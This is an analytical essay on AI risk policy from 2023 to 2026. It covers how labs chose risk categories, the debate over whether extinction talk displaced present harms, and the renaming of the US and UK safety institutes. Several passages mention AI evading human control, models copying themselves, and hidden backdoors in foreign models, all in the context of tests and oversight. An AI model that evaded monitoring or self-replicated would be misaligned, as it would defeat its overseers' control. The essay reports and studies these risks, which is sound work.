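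The return of manipulation as a risk category also counts against a strong version of the framing view. A law restored the category, the danger had not changed, and the new label did not lead to any tests, at least at first.

### Nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from its tracked list to its research list in April 2025, despite the severity of nuclear weapons. It said that a company can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also said that a builder would still need fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction), specialised equipment and secret expertise, none of which a chatbot can easily supply.

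The practical reason concerns whether the risk can be measured. The other concerns uplift, and it fits the risk-driven view quite well, since even a terrible danger can deserve low priority if AI barely changes its likelihood. But OpenAI can't be very sure that AI has so little effect, because it had just explained why it couldn't study the question properly.

Nuclear risk is a problem for the idea that categories follow existing government owners. No danger has a more powerful owner, yet nuclear risk was demoted, partly because the government controls the knowledge that testers would need. OpenAI planned to consult American officials about how to assess the risk. An owner can evidently keep a category off a developer's list as well as put one on it. Political acceptability doesn't explain the demotion either, since worrying about nuclear terrorism is hardly controversial in either party.

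OpenAI's argument is less convincing for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, because they don't require a secret bomb design or fissile material. A better reason for leaving them out may be that they would probably kill far fewer people than a nuclear bomb or a pandemic, but OpenAI said little about them separately.

The term CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) is still in use. OpenAI's 2026 legal framework uses the full term, then explains that the company builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats. A reader who assumed that nuclear risk was covered because the term includes it would overestimate the work done on it.

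### Loss of control

The 2023 order's definition included evasion of human control, but the mission page of the renamed US centre omits it and mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The danger of AI evading human control hadn't become less severe in the meantime. No government department was responsible for it in 2023 either, so the lack of a responsible department can't easily explain the omission.

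Measurability doesn't explain the change well, because tests were improving. For GPT-4, OpenAI had relied on a preliminary evaluation by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing team later became METR. The Center concluded that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own. By 2025 developers had several kinds of test for autonomy, though the Frontier Model Forum still thought the field lacked established methods. The Forum included autonomous behaviour in its list on 18 June 2025, fifteen days after the Commerce Department renamed the US centre. Industry and government came up with different lists that month, although they had access to much the same evidence.

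The administration had changed since 2023, so political acceptability is the most likely explanation for the American omission. Officials may, however, have disliked the people associated with the category more than the category itself.

The developers' lists moved in the opposite direction. Meta left out loss of control in February 2025, but its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a new section on it. Meta's criteria for including a risk barely changed between the two versions, so the criteria alone can't explain the addition. Models had become more autonomous in the meantime, which supports the risk-driven view. But the EU's code had also begun to list loss of control, and Meta doesn't say how much each change influenced its decision.

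The need for a test affected what Meta included in its loss of control category, as well as whether the category existed. Meta concentrated on two failures, in which people lose the ability to evaluate a model before deployment or to monitor it in operation. It picked these because their pathways were "identifiable and measurable", and left other threat models for later research. It didn't try to list the disasters that loss of control might cause, many of which it thought nobody could foresee.

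### Which explanation fits

The table shows whether each explanation would have predicted what happened. "Partly" means the explanation accounts for some of the case or depends on a disputed judgement.

| Case | Severity | Measurability | Government owner | Acceptable to both parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops tracking nuclear and radiological risk (2025) | No | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI drops persuasion (2025) | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
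| OpenAI starts tracking self-improvement (2025) | Partly | Yes | No | Unclear |
| US centre's list omits loss of control (2025) | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Meta adds loss of control (2026) | No | Yes | No | Unclear |

Measurability best explains the developers' choice of categories. A company that has to decide whether to release a model next month can't use a threshold without a test that shows when a model has reached it. Severity seems to be necessary, since every category on the lists could lead to a disaster, but it can't explain why some severe risks were left out.

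The evidence is mixed on whether risks became standard categories because a government agency was already responsible for them. Persuasion fits this explanation, because no American agency has the job of limiting how persuasive political speech may be, and the First Amendment would make one hard to create. But OpenAI tracks self-improvement, which no agency was responsible for, and demoted nuclear risk, which agencies already handled. Existing security bodies may have influenced methods more than the choice of risks. The Forum traces threat modelling, which means working out how an attacker might use a model, to cybersecurity and national security. It also cites the UK's National Risk Register, which calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. OpenAI also measures harm in deaths and financial damage.

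The companies' own statements give some support to the explanation that these categories became standard because they were politically acceptable. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* said that prioritising cyber, chemical and biological risks would "protect national security while promoting innovation", goals that few politicians in Washington would oppose. The Forum noted that governments in different countries generally acknowledge the risks in these frameworks, whereas views of other AI risks may vary by culture. Persuasion is much more divisive. Many Republicans regard official work on disinformation as censorship, and Senator Cruz devoted much of his letter about RAND to the same accusation.

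OpenAI dropped persuasion three months after Trump took office, but the timing is only limited evidence that party politics drove the decision. The company was backing bills on the origin of digital content in Republican-run Florida as well as Democratic-run California. Goldman and Kahn also reported that some members of the European Parliament were complaining that a draft of the EU code made testing for disinformation voluntary. Persuasion was therefore becoming a lower priority in Brussels too, where American party politics presumably mattered less.

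These cases favour a mixture of the risk-driven and institutional views. The candidates were all real and severe dangers, but which ones were listed depended on what a company could test or an administration would accept. Category names mattered less than the framing view predicts, since OpenAI dropped one of its four original categories within sixteen months and the return of its name in 2026 changed little. Framing had more influence through the definition of severe harm. Once OpenAI chose to measure it in deaths and financial losses, damage to an election could hardly qualify, even with better testing.

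OpenAI's internal discussions from early 2025 would show whether persuasion failed the severity test, the measurability test or neither. If its persuasion tests gave erratic results, the company's position would look much stronger. If the tests were reliable and models were approaching the High level, Bogen's suspicion would be hard to dismiss. The framing view may get a public test sooner, because the EU's AI Office can ask what OpenAI has done about harmful manipulation. If OpenAI responds with thresholds and trials comparable to those for biology, it will be doing work it had declined to do until the law imposed the category, and the framing view will deserve more credit than it does now.

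## Whether catastrophic-risk framing displaced present harms in 2023

OpenAI's definition of severe harm kept most present harms out of its safety framework, although the company still worked on them elsewhere. In 2023 critics feared that something similar would happen in government, and that talk of catastrophe would leave officials with less time and money for discrimination, fraud and surveillance. People often call this the distraction argument. It can mean three different things:

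- *public concern*: people who hear that AI might cause human extinction worry less about the harm it already does
- *official attention*: ministers and officials spend time on catastrophic risks that they would otherwise have spent on present harms
- *rules and resources*: present harms get fewer laws, staff or funds than they would have had without the talk of catastrophe

Claims that catastrophic-risk framing displaced present harms compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Evidence that catastrophic risks got more attention than present harms therefore doesn't prove displacement, because present harms might have got just as little attention if nobody had mentioned extinction. Evidence that present harms got some attention doesn't disprove it either, because they might otherwise have got more. One such claim can also be true while another is false. For example, the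 public could worry about biased hiring software as much as ever while a ministry moved its staff to work on the risk of biological weapons.

### The dispute

The statement of 30 May 2023, which put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, didn't mention present harms, though a preamble acknowledged that AI posed other serious risks. The next day, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published on fast.ai, asked why the signatories had singled out extinction and left climate change off their list. It also argued that if the company heads who signed thought their current systems or the next ones might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres immediately. That was a good reason to question how urgent the signatories thought the danger was, but it didn't show that anyone had stopped paying attention to other harms.

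In June, Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine could encourage countries to compete for it, bringing technology companies investment and weakening the case for regulating them. The editorial added that the idea could also let a small, fairly homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender similarly complained in Scientific American that companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

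Some people replied that governments could deal with both present harms and catastrophic risks. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued in August that the danger of catastrophe was no reason to stop talking about present harms. The philosopher Huw Price objected to the editorial on different grounds, arguing in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He estimated that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and thought that even this might be too high a risk for a technology that could end the human species. He concluded that people who want to dismiss the danger have a much heavier burden of proof than people who want to investigate it.

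Price's rule helps a government decide whether to look into a risk at all, but it is much less useful for dividing a fixed budget. Price accepted that limited time and money force choices, and recommended that the same community work on short-term and long-term risks together.

On 30 October 2023, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Prime Minister Rishi Sunak an open letter criticising the AI summit he was about to host at Bletchley Park. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, lists the organisers as Connected by Data, the Open Rights Group and the TUC, Britain's main federation of trade unions. The signatories included Amnesty International and Mozilla. They objected to the summit's focus on remote "existential risks" when people were already losing jobs because of an algorithm or being treated unfairly when they applied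 for loans. They objected just as strongly to the guest list, which they said gave a few large companies a say in the rules and left out the workers and communities most affected.

Two days later, in a speech at the American embassy in London, US Vice President Kamala Harris agreed that AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons demanded global action (*Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). She then described an old man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She wanted "AI safety" to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", adding present harms to the category while keeping catastrophic risks in it. The executive order that Biden had signed that week took much the same approach.

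### Checking the argument step by step

In the most careful examination of the distraction argument, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reduced the argument to two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions, leads companies to steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. The second is that these effects distract people from real harms. For each effect, they asked whether it had happened, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

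Funding for generative AI had risen almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for this. Executives were prominent in the debate, as they have long been in debates on tobacco and energy, though there they usually played down the risks. Companies that warned of future catastrophe would also risk frightening politicians into regulating them now. Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill on catastrophic risk in 2024 but signed several on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video.

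Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the argument was largely unsupported, though they accepted that some trade-offs were possible. For example, someone worried about bias might spend money on cleaning up training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so he has a stake in the answer. Their reasoning is persuasive on investment and executives but weaker on lawmakers, because the deepfake laws show only that present harms kept some attention. Those harms could still have lost a good deal of it.

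### What the executive order required

The executive order on AI that Biden signed in October 2023 suggests that catastrophic risks had not pushed present harms off the White House's agenda. He signed it five months after the extinction statement, at the height of the argument. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) opens by warning of fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation and lost jobs as well as risks to national security, and most of its sections on particular harms concern present ones.

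| Section | Main duties | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Safety and security | Report on the most powerful models; buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders; assess risks to critical infrastructure | AI developers, federally funded biologists, departments |
| 6. Workers | Report on job losses; publish good practice for employers | Departments |
| 7. Civil rights | Coordinate enforcement of existing law; publish guidance on hiring and tenant screening; report on AI in criminal justice | Departments |
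| 8. Consumers, patients and students | Set up a health task force and a programme to record clinical errors involving AI; write resources for schools | Departments |
| 9. Privacy | Review the personal data that agencies buy; fund research on privacy technology | Departments |
| 10. Government use of AI | Follow minimum practices wherever AI affects people's rights or safety | Departments |

The remaining sections dealt with matters such as immigration, competition and foreign policy.

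Several sections of Executive Order 14110 addressed present harms, but the duties they imposed were weaker. Only section 4 imposed new mandatory duties directly on AI companies. It used the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to require developers to report their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Until official testing guidance existed, those results had to include any tests related to biological weapons, software flaws or a model's ability to copy itself.

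The 2023 executive order on AI placed no comparable requirement on employers. It directed the Labor Secretary to publish principles for using AI at work, but private employers didn't have to follow them. On biased lending, it only "encouraged" the heads of two financial regulators to consider using their powers.

The executive order set firm rules for catastrophic risks and offered advice on other harms. The law probably explains more of this difference than displacement does. A president can't simply order independent regulators to make a rule, and the order excluded them from its definition of "agency". Employers and landlords already had to obey anti-discrimination laws, so the guidance explained how those duties applied to new software. No existing law required a developer to tell the government about a dangerous model.

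Biden could use the Defense Production Act to demand reports from AI developers because officials had classed the most powerful models as a national security matter. This would have been much harder had officials seen those models only as a consumer issue. The framing therefore helped give the government a stronger legal tool for addressing catastrophic risks, but there is little sign that it removed any legal tool for protecting civil rights.

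Section 10 of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI is the best evidence against displacement. It required minimum practices when the government used AI in ways that affected people's rights or safety. Where appropriate, agencies had to check for discrimination, tell the people affected that AI was in use, and let them appeal to a human. The order took these practices partly from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House document of October 2022 that had no legal force. Some protections against present harms therefore became more binding during the same months when talk of extinction was said to be displacing them.

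### What the Bletchley summit covered

*AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK Government's introduction for participants and the public, defined AI safety broadly as preventing and reducing harms from AI, including psychological and economic ones. But the government limited the summit mainly to two categories of risk from frontier AI, misuse and loss of control. It said that misinformation, bias and mass automation also mattered, but that other international bodies and national governments could best address them.

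The government's discussion paper for the summit had a broader scope, and the UK Government summary of it names three dangers: misuse, loss of control and social harms. The word "frontier" was also controversial. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that excluded existing models from regulation.

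The programme mostly followed the narrow scope. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) lists eight roundtables on the first day, four of them about risks. Three covered misuse, unexpected leaps in capability, and loss of control. The fourth covered the effects of frontier AI on society, including crime, elections and inequality. Its participants wanted governments to make better use of existing rules on privacy and liability, and to test models for their effects on society as well as for technical failures.

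The session on loss of control was more cautious than critics might have expected. Its summary stated that current models posed no existential risk and that it was unclear whether anyone could ever build a system that escaped human control, but that there was not enough evidence to rule it out. It also suggested that pausing some frontier development might be suitable.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), signed by 28 countries and the European Union, called fairness, bias, privacy and several other issues "critically important" and affirmed that dealing with them was urgent. But its agenda for future work covered only frontier risk: shared scientific evidence, safety tests, national policies and a research network. For bias and privacy, it welcomed the efforts of existing bodies.

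This is fairly strong evidence that the category determined what ministers discussed. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* also judged that the event had moved long-term risks to the forefront of the safety debate. But the summit existed only because Sunak wanted one on frontier AI, and without that subject there might have been no summit, rather than one on hiring software. If so, Bletchley mostly drew new attention to catastrophic risks, and took from present harms only the time that the same ministers and officials would otherwise have spent on them.

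The defence that others were handling present harms turned out to be partly true. In September 2024 the UK, the United States and the EU signed a Council of Europe treaty on AI, human rights and democracy. Domestically, the UK government was relying on a March 2023 white paper that asked existing regulators to apply principles but gave them no new legal duty to do so.

The difference between the two governments also had a practical cause. Biden's order gave tasks to dozens of departments and agencies, so assigning the Energy Department work on nuclear threats did not reduce the housing department's work on tenant screening. The Bletchley summit lasted two days and had room for about 100 people. Displacement is much more likely when time and seats are scarce, and the guest list was one of the main complaints in the letter to Sunak.

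### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

Only the claim about public concern has had a direct experimental test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

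One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

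The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not measured | +0.25* |
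| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines clearly made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If anything, they also made people think it was more capable of causing immediate harm, which is the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts. Every group in the June experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

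One result fit the distraction argument. In May, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, with a corrected p-value of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The larger June experiment found no such fall, so the May result looks like chance. But the June participants were all American, so the experiment can't rule out a different reaction among the British.

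The design has other limits. Five headlines provide little exposure, and by 2024 people in the control group had probably already heard a year of warnings about extinction. Participants also rated each harm separately, so they could give every harm a 9. Hoes cautiously said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present problems.

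### From personal concern to institutions

People can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, but officials have limited time, and work on biological weapons leaves less of it for welfare algorithms. Suppose a ministry has 12 people working on AI, all on discrimination and privacy, and the minister moves eight of them to frontier models after a frightening briefing. A survey that month might find the public just as worried about discrimination as before, although the ministry now had four people working on it.

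Public opinion may also be a poor guide to AI policy. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, and respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They point out that elites and institutions largely determine what happens on issues the public doesn't rank highly. If that was true of AI in 2023, a few dozen officials could have changed their priorities that year with hardly any effect on public concern and hardly any pressure from it.

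The experiments are therefore strong evidence against the claim that catastrophic-risk framing reduced public concern about present harms, but they provide little evidence about whether it drew official attention, rules and resources away from those harms.

### Searches, donations and laws

Other attempts to measure displacement used records of what people and institutions did. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the May statement and after Bletchley. In a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. The researchers are advocates who want the public to demand stronger rules, and several of them take extinction risk seriously, so they probably would have preferred a different result. It suggests that the 2023 warnings never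 drew enough public interest to take much away from other issues.

The search analysis that Swoboda and colleagues cite estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in other AI topics from January 2022 onwards. A one-standard-deviation rise in interest in existential risk was associated with a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. For most topics, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. These estimates rely on the assumption that no outside factor affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely because a single news story could easily raise both.

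Grants are closer to the claim about resources. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, which works out at

$570,000 ÷ 5 = $114,000 a year

$1,330,000 ÷ 3 ≈ $443,000 a year

Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute also rose, from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. Foundations can take months to approve grants, so Ford may have planned these before anyone signed the extinction statement. There is stronger evidence that the debate influenced the $200 million that ten philanthropies pledged in November. Harris announced the pledge as a response to her own call, in a speech that challenged the narrow meaning of "existential". In this case, the argument over catastrophic risk may have helped to bring in money for present harms.

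Policy output is harder to interpret. Between June and November 2023, members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy technology and election interference. This suggests that they hadn't forgotten present harms, but introducing a bill takes little effort, and a count of bills can't show how many more there might have been if catastrophic risk had received less attention.

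### After the order's repeal

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, in item (ggg) of an order that cancelled dozens of policies, according to U.S. Code notes. Later that month he told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies had already published guidance and set conditions for grants, and the new administration could now keep, change or drop each of these.

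The order's provisions on catastrophic risk did not consistently outlast those on present harms. They should have lasted longer if officials had come to regard catastrophic risk as the serious part of the order and present harms as an extra.

| Provision | What happened after January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Mandatory reports from AI developers | Lost their basis; Trump's order of June 2026 relies on voluntary access |
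| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | An order of May 2025 told officials to revise or replace the rules |
| Minimum practices for the government's own AI | A White House memorandum of April 2025 kept testing, human oversight and appeals, but dropped a separate duty to reduce algorithmic discrimination |
| Measures against discrimination in the wider economy | Lost White House support; an order of April 2025 told agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes |

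The strongest provision on catastrophic risk ended, while one of the strongest on present harms survived in reduced form. Either result would be surprising if the administration had simply ranked risks by how catastrophic they were.

Law and party politics explain the pattern better. Congress had already passed laws requiring guidance on how agencies use AI, so the White House needed some version of those rules. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule for developers in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office, which made the reporting requirement easy to abandon. Trump removed measures against discrimination as part of his wider campaign against diversity and equity policies, and he would almost certainly have done so even if nobody had raised the risk of extinction.

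A present harm could still lead to legislation if both parties cared about it. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Biden's order had addressed such AI-made images through a report, technical guidance and recommendations to federal agencies, none of which made publishing them a crime. Women in the situation Harris described in London, where an abusive partner threatens a woman with deepfake photographs, therefore got stronger legal protection under an administration that had repealed the order.

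The repeal supports the view that interests and institutions set priorities, at least in deciding which policies lasted. Framing better explains the agenda at Bletchley, where the organisers' categories largely determined what ministers discussed.

British government staff records would be the best further evidence on displacement. They would show how many officials worked on frontier AI and how many on the white paper in each month of 2023. If the frontier team was made up of new recruits, the summit probably took very little away from work on present harms. If the team took people from the white paper and nobody replaced them, the critics were right about the UK. In the US, early drafts of the civil rights section would show whether the White House had considered stronger duties and, if so, whether it dropped them for legal reasons or to make room for something else.

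## What changed when safety institutes were renamed

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute, which it had launched at Bletchley, the AI Security Institute. That June the Trump administration dropped "Safety" from the name of the US institute. Critics thought both governments were giving up part of the institutes' work. British ministers replied that the new name only described what their institute already did.

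If the ministers were right, the institute should have studied much the same risks before and after it was renamed in February 2025. If its work changed with the name, research with no obvious link to security, such as studies of misalignment or AI's social effects, should have shrunk.

### The British government's reasons

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government said the name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team would study, among other subjects, how to stop abusers from using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The institute would also assess frontier models with the Ministry of Defence's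 science laboratory.

In the same announcement, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament titled *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". He added that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which is meant to help organisations adopt AI safely.

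These assurances are hard to reconcile, because Kyle could exclude bias without changing the institute's work only if hardly anyone there was studying bias.

In his letter to the committee chair, Kyle also justified the change by saying that it matched what the public expected of such a body, and that AI capabilities relevant to national security had shown a "clear upward trend" for 18 months. The trend is a good reason to do more work on weapons and hacking, but it would justify dropping work on bias only if the institute lacked the staff to do both, which Kyle didn't claim.

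### The British institute's work before and after

The institute's remit in 2023 was broad. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (the American non-profit that organised the extinction statement), listed four kinds of risk the institute would evaluate: misuse, societal impacts, the safety and security of AI systems, and loss of control. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* recalled in 2025 that Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the institute, had named bias and misinformation among the social harms it would explore.

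Hogarth's account has some support too. When the UK AI Safety Institute opened, the government gave it the advisory board of the taskforce it replaced, and that board included senior national security figures. The institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* describes early tests that included uplift studies and evaluations of AI agents.

The UK AI Safety Institute also hired people to study social effects. In a progress report from early 2024, it announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would lead its work on societal impacts as a research director. At the time, the institute had 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. Giving a senior post to this subject suggests that its concerns extended beyond weapons and hacking.

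The table compares the institute's subjects under its two names.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2023 to early 2025 | AI Security Institute, from February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and hacking | Uplift studies and other tests of misuse | Research on cyber misuse and dual-use science |
| Other crime | Part of the remit | A separate team, working with the Home Office |
| Loss of control | One of four main risks; tests of AI agents | Research on autonomy, alignment and control |
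| Social effects | A research director for societal impacts | Research on societal resilience and human influence |
| Bias | In the remit at the launch | Excluded by ministers |

The entries for the later period come mostly from the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, which lists six areas of risk. Only three (cyber misuse, dual-use science and criminal misuse) closely match the reasons Kyle gave for the new name. The others are autonomous systems, societal resilience, and human influence, which includes the use of AI to manipulate people. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has chapters on loss of control and societal impacts. In one set of tests, researchers measured whether models could do AI research and copy themselves to other computers, both in simplified form.

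The renamed institute called for research on both misuse and alignment. Its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, was for research on preventing misuse, according to techUK (2025), a trade association for technology companies. That focus fits the new name. The institute then launched the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Leads the Way with £15m AI Alignment Project* lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the Canadian AI Safety Institute among the partners. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser sit on the project's advisory board, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

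In practice, "security" was broad enough to cover most of what "safety" had covered, including alignment research. Security usually involves an attacker, and a misaligned model can do damage without one, but Kyle had left room for this research by telling Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves.

Kyle's claim holds up well for weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, and reasonably well for social effects. It fails for bias, at least as a description of the remit, because Sunak had included bias and Kyle took it out. Bias left the agenda because ministers excluded it by name, which the new category didn't require. Biased hiring software, for example, could have come under societal resilience, which the institute defines as risks that emerge as widely used AI interacts with the economy and society.

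An earlier renaming had moved more work. According to *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023), when the Frontier AI Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two of its core jobs stayed in the technology department: finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. Ministers had evidently decided to separate the study of AI's risks from the promotion of AI, and the new name followed from that decision.

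### British critics of the change

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned" about the exclusion of bias. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms. Kyle replied that other programmes were dealing with them. That only partly answers the concern, because a scheme to support technical remedies for bias doesn't do the same job as a public body that tests the most capable models before release.

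The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies' power, had a different objection. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, wanted more attention to security. She noted that AI companies were starting to sell frontier models for military and intelligence work, although attackers can exploit the models' weaknesses and extract sensitive training data. She welcomed signs that the renamed institute might investigate these problems, but warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would lead to the approval of systems before they were ready. She also wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships.

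The point about independence was timely because the government had announced an agreement with Anthropic on the same day as the new name. The agreement was with a different government unit and concerned public services and scientific research, though Anthropic's chief executive also promised to keep working closely with the institute. There is some evidence that the institute's tests of commercial models aren't superficial. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety documents list several vulnerabilities the institute found. But Khlaaf's warning was mainly about defence systems, and those vulnerabilities can't show how carefully anyone tests a model for military use.

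### The American institute's second name

Officials in Washington seem to have chosen the tasks before they settled on the name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (29 May 2025) reported that the administration planned to keep "Safety" in the name. According to a source who had seen an early draft of the press release, the renamed body would have largely the same responsibilities as before. Five days later the Commerce Department announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

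The U.S. Department of Commerce gave the centre tasks that were largely about national security, even though Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained in the announcement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre was to test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattack, look for hidden backdoors and other covert behaviour in the AI systems of America's adversaries, and assess how widely people were adopting foreign AI. It was also given a task closer to trade policy than to testing, which was to oppose foreign regulations that the administration thought burdensome.

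Some supporters of the old institute were relieved. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, as calling the change "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Much of the centre's later work supports this reading. NIST's news page lists guidance on the statistics of AI evaluations, a review of how to monitor systems after release, and joint work with the British institute. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models as it had under Biden. Its staff included Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models and whose title was still head of AI safety.

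The clearest addition was the testing of Chinese models. The centre published research on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and later assessed GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, another Chinese company. Kyle had also told the British institute to test models from any country. DeepSeek had surprised both governments with a cheap and capable model in January 2025, and that release probably explains this work better than either new name does.

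In May 2026 the US government expanded its AI testing while dropping "safety" from the name of a NIST consortium, so the name change alone was a misleading sign of its policy. Early that month the government signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change from the administration's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. At the end of the month NIST's AI Safety Consortium, which brings in outside organisations, became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The National (2026) reported NIST's explanation that the group had new goals, including innovation and the adoption of AI.

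### "Super Intelligence"

The centre's third name came from President Trump's dislike of the word "artificial". On 19 September 2026 he asked his followers on social media to choose between alternatives such as "Superior Intelligence" and "Extreme Intelligence", and three days later he told the United Nations General Assembly that the new term would be "Super Intelligence", as Hendrix recounts. On 29 September, the White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) made the new term the policy of the executive branch. The order's stated reason was that the term better captured the technology's promise and rapidly advancing capabilities, and it did not mention a new danger or a new approach to an existing one.

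The order changed no one's legal duties. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording until someone amends them. The order borrows a legal definition that covers every machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, so "Super Intelligence" currently includes spam filters.

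By the day after the order, NIST had retitled its general page on AI, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*. The testing centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its mandate is the same as the one Lutnick announced in June 2025, except that "SI" replaces "AI" and "NIST staff" replaces two references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. It lists the same three demonstrable risks in the same order.

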